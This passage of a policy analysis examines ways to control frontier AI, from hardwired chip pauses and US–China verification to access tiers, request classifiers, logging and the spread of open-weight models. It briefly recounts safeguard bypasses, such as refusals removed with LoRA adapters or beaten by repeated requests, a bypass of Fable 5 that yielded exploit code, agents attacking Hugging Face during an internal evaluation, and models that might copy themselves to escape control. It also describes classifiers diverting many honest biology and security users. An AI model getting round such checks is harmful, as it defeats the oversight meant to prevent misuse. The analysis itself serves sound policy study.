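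- Speed achieved: 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second.
- Time for 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP: 10<sup>28</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>) = 6.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about two years.

Secretly running so many chips for two years would be very difficult, but the same chips could match Astra's run in about ten weeks. The plan is therefore better at stopping anyone from going far beyond today's frontier than at stopping a lagging country from reaching it.

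Those 200,000 chips are also only 1% of the world's stock, so governments would have to phase out more than 99% of it to leave too few for such a run. Owners would resist losing hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Waiting until the chips reach the end of their normal working lives would be cheaper, but it would prolong the period when cheating is easiest.

### Consent from Washington and Beijing

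Holliday and his colleagues studied only a scenario in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might interest China in joining. Fithian expects that the suppliers' governments could greatly slow a superpower that refused to take part, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree.

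The United States could not stop AI development alone for ten years and keep its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. These figures are close to the estimates of Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project. They suggest that the United States might keep its lead through a milder slowdown, but would lose it within about a year if it stopped completely.

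Some of the companies that would have to stop are also opposed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The hardwired pause mainly addresses the objection that a pause is infeasible. Lifland disagrees with Amodei and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate with China.

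Even if both governments signed, each might be tempted to cheat. Eichengreen and colleagues argue, however, that the two countries are in a *repeated game*, in which cheating now means losing the benefits of cooperation later. If an agreement with *T* years left is worth *b* per year to a country, and cheating would bring a one-off gain of *g*, the country does better to comply as long as *b* × *T* is greater than *g*. Monitoring helps by exposing a violation before the violator has gained much.

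This reply has two weaknesses. With a fixed ten-year term, *T* shrinks every year, so the temptation to cheat grows. The reply also assumes that the other country can still retaliate, but a country that gained a decisive lead by cheating might have nothing to fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance. In an ordinary pause, computing power keeps growing, so a secret project can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond.

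The hardwired pause handles this problem better than a ban that leaves chip production alone. The stock of training-capable chips would shrink during the pause, and neither country would have a huge new supply when it ended, which would limit the rapid catch-up that the AI Futures Project fears when an agreement ends. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), such a catch-up can even reduce total risk, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous stage. But faster progress could increase the risk if the danger of each step rises more than proportionally with speed.

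Eichengreen and colleagues also point to the containment of nuclear weapons as a reason to try. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against AI treaties, draws the opposite lesson. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with five recognised nuclear states, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. The piece argues that American protection of allies did more than the treaty to keep the number down. Four new nuclear states in half a century is not a bad record for a plan that aims to gain ten years, but a similar record would be terrible if a single violator could build a superintelligence.

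### Frozen models and market power

If nobody can train new frontier models during the pause, the owners of the best existing ones will have no new competitors. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that these developers could become privileged monopolists, and say regulation would have to stop them from exploiting their position. Governments could approve good open-weight models, which any chipmaker could then build into its products, as Taalas did with Llama. They could also regulate prices, as they do for electricity networks.

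The models would also become outdated. An old model can still answer questions about recent events if its software supplies it with news articles or search results. But correcting unwanted behavior or a security flaw often takes further training, which would have to be done on one of the remaining chips that can train models. Owners of chips that accept any approved model could then load the corrected version, while owners of chips with the weights built into the silicon would need new hardware. Taalas claims that it can deliver chips with a new model about two months after receiving the weights, because it has to change only two of roughly 100 layers of wiring. Even at that speed, an attacker could exploit a known flaw for months, and replacing millions of chips would be expensive.

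### Training that uses restricted chips

A violator might move part of a training run onto inference-only chips. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at tasks can take 84% of the chip time. If inference-only chips accepted any weights and worked as fast as ordinary ones, a run that normally occupies 100,000 chips would need only 16,000 chips that can train. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of that size. Chips limited to approved models would block this route, because the violator has to load new weights after each update. Those chips could still be used to generate training text for a different model.

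Researchers have also fine-tuned language models with forward passes alone. They change all the weights slightly in a random direction, see whether the output improves, and adjust the weights accordingly. Each trial gives one number for the whole model, while a backward pass gives a gradient for every weight, so the method is much too slow to pre-train a frontier model today. A ten-year pause would give people a strong reason to improve it. If they succeeded, chips that hinder only the backward pass would offer little protection.

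Holliday says the chips would stop AI systems from training their own successors, just as they would stop people. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* points out that automated researchers need training compute for their experiments, which a pause would limit. But a growing supply of inference-only chips could still run more and more of these researchers to look for training methods that need less compute. Any method they found would reduce the number of hidden chips a violator needs. The hardwired pause acts mainly on compute, but Scher argues that a durable halt must also cover algorithms and data because of such advances.

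### An access control built into hardware

A chip that runs only approved models is also an access control, because it limits what its owner can run even on a private machine that no provider monitors. Barnett mentions checks of this kind as one way to contain catastrophically dangerous models if anyone creates them, although governments would then have to monitor even small clusters. Graphics cards, ordinary processors and any old AI chips still in circulation could keep running unapproved models.

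The chip also controls only which model runs, not who uses it or why, so it would not stop anyone from using the model for phishing. The owner may also be able to change how the model behaves. The HC1 has memory for LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), and researchers have used such adapters to remove other models' refusals to answer harmful requests. A government could require approval for every adapter, or allow only chips that do not accept them. Either rule would make it harder for hospitals and law firms to adapt the model to their work.

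## Controlling access through companies that host models

Unlike a chip that accepts only approved models, a company that hosts a model can consider who is asking, because every request comes from an account. Two kinds of company can control access this way. A *model provider*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can read what its customers ask. A *cloud company* that rents out chips usually knows only who its customers are, how much hardware they rent and for how long, because they install their own software.

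| Step | What it can catch | What gets past it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | People who need to stay anonymous or whom the company has banned | False papers, borrowed accounts, dishonest insiders | Personal documents, sometimes equipment |
| Sort customers into tiers | Strangers who want dangerous functions | Anyone using an approved customer's account | Waiting for approval, with a weaker model meanwhile |
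| Screen requests and answers | Requests that look dangerous | Harmful tasks that look ordinary | Refusals and weaker answers |
| Keep logs | Misuse spread over many conversations | Misuse spread over many accounts | Less privacy |
| Suspend access | Known offenders | Offenders who open a new account | Interrupted work if the company or government is wrong |

A cloud company can do all of this except screening, unless it also hosts the model itself.

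### Who is asking

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security specialists more freedom to use its models for finding and fixing software flaws. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual applicants must be at least 18. Approval is not automatic, and OpenAI also considers what applicants intend to do and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals also need OpenAI's stronger account protection, which includes hardware security keys. These small devices cost a few tens of dollars and prove that the account holder is present, which makes an account harder to steal or lend than one protected only by a password.

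An identity check reveals little about intentions, because an employee of an approved company who plans an attack can pass it with genuine papers. The provider may also know which company holds an account but not who uses it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into products and services for their own customers. OpenAI then depends on those firms to know who the final users are.

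### One model at several levels of access

Access tiers let a provider release a model widely while restricting its most dangerous functions to a few users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI planned to offer Astra generally but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and later include members of Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier.

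An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company declined to name them, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose fairly between competing security firms, or whether a hospital network that needed the tool was left out. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the choice because it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

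Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable users can look for vulnerabilities in software, but requests to write code that exploits them go to a weaker model. Users apply for Mythos through one of two programmes, for cyber defenders or for life scientists. At launch in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a power company elsewhere that ran the same software as an American one had to defend it with a weaker tool.

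Approval for a tier may give a defender less than it seems to. In August 2026 OpenAI tested how often its models answered requests for advanced cyber work, such as getting past a login system. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. The version for Daybreak Blue members, which is the same model without its outer cyber filters, answered 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, answered 95%. Removing the filters from Sol made little difference, probably because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse.

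Each additional member of a tier helps with defence and is also another place from which access can leak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of organisations with access to an earlier Mythos model at about 200 in June. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one would do so is:

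1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> = about 87%.

The 1% is only an illustration. But it shows why a provider still has to watch what approved customers do.

### Screening requests and answers

Providers screen requests with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for signs of a forbidden task in the user's request or the model's answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company decides which requests its classifiers block. Many cyber requests are ambiguous because they could come from an attacker or a defender, and the classifiers block these as well as the plainly harmful ones. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

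Access controls can block a lot of legitimate biology research. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either could look like preparation for a poisoning, and someone planning a poisoning can describe it as drug research. Anthropic therefore blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions when it launched the model in June 2026, and sent those questions to a weaker model instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

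In August the company retrained the classifier, and these diversions fell by about 85%. People could then ask about their lab results or study for a biology exam without being diverted, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model. Twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its programme for life scientists. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were limited to weaker models in the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Anthropic describes the alternative as holding Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months.

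Harmful requests are rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Tech Jacks Solutions quotes Anthropic as saying that the safeguards diverted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch. Suppose that the figure is 5%, that one session in 100,000 is malicious, and that the classifiers catch 99% of those. For every 100 million sessions, the result is:

- Malicious sessions caught: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
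- Honest sessions diverted: about 5 million.

The provider would divert about 5,000 honest sessions for each malicious one. That is workable if diverted users only get a weaker answer, but the provider could hardly close an account each time. For the same reason, if a government required providers to report every blocked request to the police, most of the reports would be about honest people.

The company can reduce these interruptions by making the classifiers more precise or by allowing more requests. Anthropic did both for Fable 5.1. Programmers saw about 60% fewer interruptions from its cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic had decided to let everyone search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the model takes without authorisation, and this monitoring can stop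 a long task unrelated to security.

Users can sometimes get round any of these safeguards, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to build a model that fully resists such attempts.

### Logs and privacy

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project split across many innocent-looking conversations. Logs let the provider compare conversations and investigate after an attack. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations for this purpose.

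Companies that handle medical records or trade secrets often insist that a provider keep none of their data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing business customers' traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After customers objected to its data policy, the company designed a system that stores the logs on cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's staff do any human review.

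This should suit a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee. It offers less protection against a company set up to misuse the model, because the reviewer and the offender would be the same. Much depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses which customers may use the system.

### Fake accounts

The main evidence on fake accounts comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reports that companies often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It considers the practice a safety risk because those companies may release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. These claims come from Anthropic itself, which also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its products.

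Having many accounts is very useful to a copier. If it has 5,000 accounts and each requests 200 answers a day, averaging 1,000 tokens per answer, it collects a billion tokens a day. A programmer's automated tools could easily send as many requests as any one of these accounts.

- Text collected per day: 5,000 × 200 × 1,000 = 1 billion tokens.
- Cost at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million tokens of output: $50,000 a day, plus the cost of the questions.
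- Text collected in 52 days: 52 billion tokens, for $2.6 million.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, someone could train the open-weight model Kimi K2 further on up to about 52 billion tokens of text without reporting it. Weak account checks can therefore undermine a training limit as well as an access control.

A cap on each account's use would not stop this copier unless it was low enough to obstruct ordinary programmers. The provider has to notice that the accounts belong together, perhaps because they share payment details, are active at the same times or send similar questions. That requires collecting and comparing more information about all customers. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like distillation and has removed a function that copiers exploited, starting with new accounts to give existing customers time to adapt their software.

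A stolen or shared account is harder to recognise than a batch of fake ones because it has a real owner and a normal history. Hardware keys make it inconvenient to lend an account, but an approved user can still enter questions for someone else.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government took the bluntest of the five steps in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued it under its export control powers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

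Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality on the spot. An identity check helps enforce a rule only if it establishes the fact the rule depends on. The company's records did not show which passport each user held, though they might have shown whether a customer had paid.

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

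Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had seen the Amazon report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

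The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also explains why customers would find such an order hard to obey. A company's sales software may automatically send requests to the model on behalf of staff in several countries, and US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export. The company would therefore have to find every program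 that calls the model and establish the nationality of all their users.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. But the scale is voluntary, and the companies writing it sell or host the models it would apply to.

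### Rules for cloud companies and for weights

Governments can also require cloud companies to screen their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that cloud services still had no dedicated control regime in February 2026. It cites reports that users linked to China hid behind intermediaries in countries with looser rules to rent computing power.

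Export controls were written for goods that cross a border, but a customer who rents a chip in another country never receives it. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud services under export control law, but Congress was still considering the bill in February. By then, the Commerce Department had begun using licences for the same purpose. Since January 2026, companies seeking to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China must disclose who will use them remotely. In November 2026, the department issued a broader rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips.

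Many proposals would require cloud companies to look more closely at customers whose use passes a threshold. Tang and Tran warn that a customer can divide the work among several accounts. Experts they consulted suggested that the threshold might have to be ten times lower if someone could split a job across ten clusters. To limit training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, cloud companies would have to examine rentals that could perform 10<sup>25</sup>. They would also have to compare payments, identities and patterns of use across accounts. Universities and startups would bear much of the loss of privacy, although some experts thought a carefully chosen threshold would still exclude routine work.

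Controlling access through hosting companies works much better for training a model than for running one, because splitting up a training run slows it down, while copies of a finished model can run separately. Two rented servers are enough to run a leading open model, so a threshold low enough to cover that use would also cover a great many ordinary business customers.

A government can also control where providers put the weights. On 13 January 2025 the United States published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No known model had yet passed that threshold, and the law firm Steptoe estimated that much computation would cost about $70 million.

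The framework sorted countries into three groups. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* counts 18 allies with broad exemptions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced an effective ban, while most of the world could obtain chips and weights on conditions. The largest American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and report regularly on where they had placed advanced chips and closed weights.

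Such a rule guards against theft and foreign governments seizing servers. It does little to prevent misuse by customers, because customers abroad can use a model without receiving its weights. The framework also didn't cover open weights, and DeepSeek published those of R1 a week later. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, and promised a much simpler replacement. Critics had argued that the limits on chips would push the middle group of countries towards Chinese suppliers. The order against Fable 5 a year later also relied on export control powers, but it restricted the use of a service and extended to people inside the United States.

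### Why screening needs nearly complete coverage

Screening covers only the machines where it is installed. In his catalogue of ways to verify a halt to AI research, Scher considers running classifiers on every prompt and response to detect forbidden research. He concludes that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters, because running a model takes few chips.

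The world has 20.2 million AI chips. The table gives the share of them that would be enough for a violation if it escaped inspection, which determines how complete the coverage would have to be.

| Activity | H100s needed | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a year | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 30,000 copies of a model doing research | 960 | 0.005% |
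| One copy of a leading open model | 16 | 0.00008% |

Users with something to hide will look for a host that doesn't screen its customers. If 99 out of 100 hosts screened, the checks would inconvenience nearly all honest users, and a criminal could still use the one host that didn't screen.

The argument is weaker while a single company holds the weights. Every outside request for Astra's cyber functions has to pass OpenAI's checks, however many unmonitored clusters exist elsewhere. This protection lasts until someone steals the weights or another developer offers a comparable model with weaker checks. In the Amazon case, according to Anthropic, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June could already have obtained the same help from several other models.

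Controls also have to cover the provider's own use of its models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation without the safeguards used on its public service. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. It has since tightened its internal controls, and it gives Astra's customers monitoring similar to what it uses internally.

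A government could require every developer to screen its internal work as strictly as its customers' requests. Scher thinks a company that already screens for misuse could add forbidden AI research to its list fairly easily. Proving to an outside inspector that nothing had bypassed the screening would be much harder. The inspector would need to know about every cluster where the company could run the model and check that the classifiers were working on each one.

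## Controlling people who hold their own copy

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights has no account that a provider could close. To stop that person from running the model, a government would have to know that they have the weights and suitable hardware, find out what they are running, and act against them. Each of these steps is harder than it is for a large training site.

| What the government needs | Large training site | Private copy |
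|---|---|---|
| To know who has the weights | Only a few developers train models of that size | Anyone may have downloaded the file or received it from someone else |
| To know who has the hardware | Thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply | Two servers, or an ordinary computer for a smaller model |
| To see what the hardware is doing | Inspectors can visit and attach sensors | Someone has to search a private machine or install software on it |
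| To act | One company with assets to lose | Many individuals, some of them anonymous or abroad |

### Why nobody can recall a model

Many copies of a model exist before its developer publishes it, because groups of chips train copies of it side by side. If each group had 128 chips, Meta's 16,384 chips would have held 128 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. Developers also save *checkpoints*, snapshots of the weights from which they can restart after a fault. Meta's run broke down more than 400 times, and a developer that saved one checkpoint per breakdown would make that many, though it would probably delete most of them. Developers then copy the finished weights to every cluster that serves customers.

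Inspectors can watch a developer wipe a drive, but that doesn't rule out a copy on another drive. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the spread if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group. But confirming that nobody in the group had made further copies would be extremely difficult. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download.

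Copying is also quick. At one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast home connection, a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours:

- 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second = 8,000 seconds.

Publishing the weights permanently removes most of the developer's control, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

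Future models might be able to copy themselves without a person's help. Barnett considers systems that could obtain computing power and move their own weights to new servers. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disrupting electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might not be enough.

### How many copies are in use

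Download counts give a first impression of how widely open-weight models are copied. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that people downloaded its open-weight Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

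These numbers are a poor guide to how many people hold a dangerous model. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new server, and people can make any number of private copies from one download. Tiny models, those with fewer than a billion weights, also account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report.

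Users also change the models they download. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. According to Constellation Research, users added 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. A government keeping a list of forbidden files would have to check about 200 new ones a day for the Qwen family alone.

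Internet scans provide evidence that people run their own copies of models. Many use a free program called Ollama. When installed directly on a computer, it normally accepts requests only from other programs on that machine, but some owners open it to the whole internet, where anyone can find and use it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days.

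Xu, Li and colleagues scanned for exposed servers every day for a year (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). They found 152,137 internet addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and more than a quarter on just one. On an average day, about 770 new addresses appeared and about as many disappeared. Some owners may have shut their servers down, while others may have received a new address.

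Both scans leave out everyone whose server is closed to outsiders, and nobody has a good way to estimate their number. The scans also don't show how many people run models close to the frontier. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often takes up only 271 megabytes. In the SentinelLABS scan, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights, which a laptop can hold.

A government could reach only some of the owners of even these visible servers. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the observations by Xu and colleagues. These companies know who pays for each machine and can switch it off. Many of the other servers are on home networks, where no company has that power. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for 16% to 19% of machines, depending on the method. It concluded that no central action could switch off the whole system.

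The scans also suggest that few owners would replace a model if its developer published a safer version. Xu and colleagues checked whether owners had installed fixes for five known security flaws in Ollama, two of which could let an attacker run programs on the owner's machine. Owners had upgraded at between 0.43% and 2.90% of the affected addresses by the end of the study. Many other addresses had disappeared, so the true rate may be higher. But these owners had a much stronger personal reason to update than someone asked to give up a more capable model.

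Over time, a given level of performance also becomes possible on more common hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A particular dangerous capability could take longer to reach such machines. But if the pattern continues, a rule that applies to a few thousand server owners one year could apply to millions of people with gaming computers the next.

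### Looking inside private machines

A government that knew who had suitable hardware would still have to find out what they were running. It could check the files on a machine against a list of forbidden ones by comparing *hashes*, short codes calculated from each file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash. Compressing a model changes nearly all of its contents, and 72% of the model versions that SentinelLABS saw used four-bit compression. Software that tested how a model behaves could recognise altered copies, but would need far more access to the machine.

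If chips ran only approved models, no one would need to read people's files. Scher points out that the closest precedent is digital rights management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and software and has a poor record. One person who breaks the protection can share the method or the unlocked file with everyone else. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as low in readiness, meaning that no working prototypes exist. They hope any monitoring regime could exempt these computers, unless sufficiently advanced models had already spread.

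Police can already use traditional methods. Scher's options include search warrants, informants and sting operations against people willing to rent out chips for forbidden work. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards work best against organisations, because someone who runs a model alone at home has no colleagues to report them.

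Police also need a reason to suspect someone before they can get a warrant. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that removed a model's safety rules, but only because their owners had left them exposed. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

General monitoring would fill this gap but greatly reduce privacy. Hospitals, law firms and journalists may host their own models because they must not send confidential material to another company. A program that checked what they asked the model would collect medical records, legal advice and the names of sources. Anyone who broke into the monitoring system could also read this material. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of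 legitimate research.

Mistakes would affect many people even if the monitoring were accurate. Suppose a government monitored 100 million computers and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each year:

- 100 million × 0.001 = 100,000 innocent owners a year.

Police would have to search these people's homes or ignore most of the alarms.

How much monitoring a government would need depends on the danger. It can investigate fraud after the crime, with a warrant to search one suspect's machine, and leave everyone else alone. But if one user could cause a catastrophe, punishing that person afterwards would help little, so officials would face much more pressure to monitor everyone in advance. Shavit wanted to avoid this situation by regulating training.

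### Encryption and music

Governments and companies have tried before to control digital files that ordinary people could copy. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally export only programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters published the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. By then tens of millions of people were using web browsers with built-in encryption, while there had been only a handful of court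 cases over the export rules. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

The export rules had more effect on companies than on individuals. Netscape, which made the leading browser, produced a weaker version for foreign customers because it had a business to lose. A release rule for AI developers could work the same way as long as the leading developers are under the government's jurisdiction.

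American record companies took ordinary users to court directly. In September 2003 they sued 261 people for sharing music online, and by the time they gave up mass lawsuits in late 2008 they had taken legal action against about 35,000. Surveys by the Pew Research Center suggest that about 35 million American adults were downloading music in the spring of 2003. The chance of legal action over five years was therefore roughly:

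- 35,000 ÷ 35 million = 1 in 1,000.

The campaign had some effect at first. Pew's estimate fell to about 18 million by the end of 2003, although some people may only have become less willing to admit to downloading. Most defendants settled for a few thousand dollars, and very few cases went to trial.

People who run AI models privately would be harder to find than the music sharers. The record companies' investigators could join a file-sharing network and see the internet addresses of people offering songs. Someone who runs a model on a closed server offers nothing to strangers and doesn't need to be online.

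Hardware requirements make AI easier to control than music or encryption, at least for now. Any home computer of the time could play a song or run PGP, while a leading open model needs a powerful server. AI models also become outdated, so stopping new releases would gradually reduce the value of the copies already in circulation. This would not help with capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. For example, an old model that gives reliable guidance on making a biological weapon would be as dangerous in ten years as it is today.

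Controls on who can run a model would also have to stop a larger share of people than controls on music copying did. Halving the number of people who copied music was useful to the record companies, but the same reduction might leave millions able to run a catastrophically dangerous model. Cheap legal music services gave people a reason to stop sharing files, and cheap hosted models may persuade most people not to run their own, but people with something to hide would be the least likely to switch.

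### How much time a rule on hosted services buys

A rule that applies only to hosted services can keep a capability from the public until an open-weight model has it too. Several groups have estimated this delay by comparing open models with closed ones.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each day from January to May 2026, it calculated how long ago the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

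AISI tested how well models can attack computer systems. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. On 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so that test doesn't show how well either model would attack a well-protected company.

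| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber ability of open models released in January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

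The estimates use different tests, so they don't show a clear trend, but they all put the delay before open models match closed ones at less than a year. If the latest figure holds, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 abilities by about March or April 2027. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

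The cost of running the models would not add much to the delay. AISI estimated that one long attempt at an attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models. AISI also had little trouble with refusals from the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times.

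Six months is still useful if defenders use the best closed models to find and fix security flaws in that time, and the fixes reach users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A hosted-only rule therefore protects a cloud company that can update its machines in a day much better than it protects a hospital that takes months.

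### What society gains from open weights

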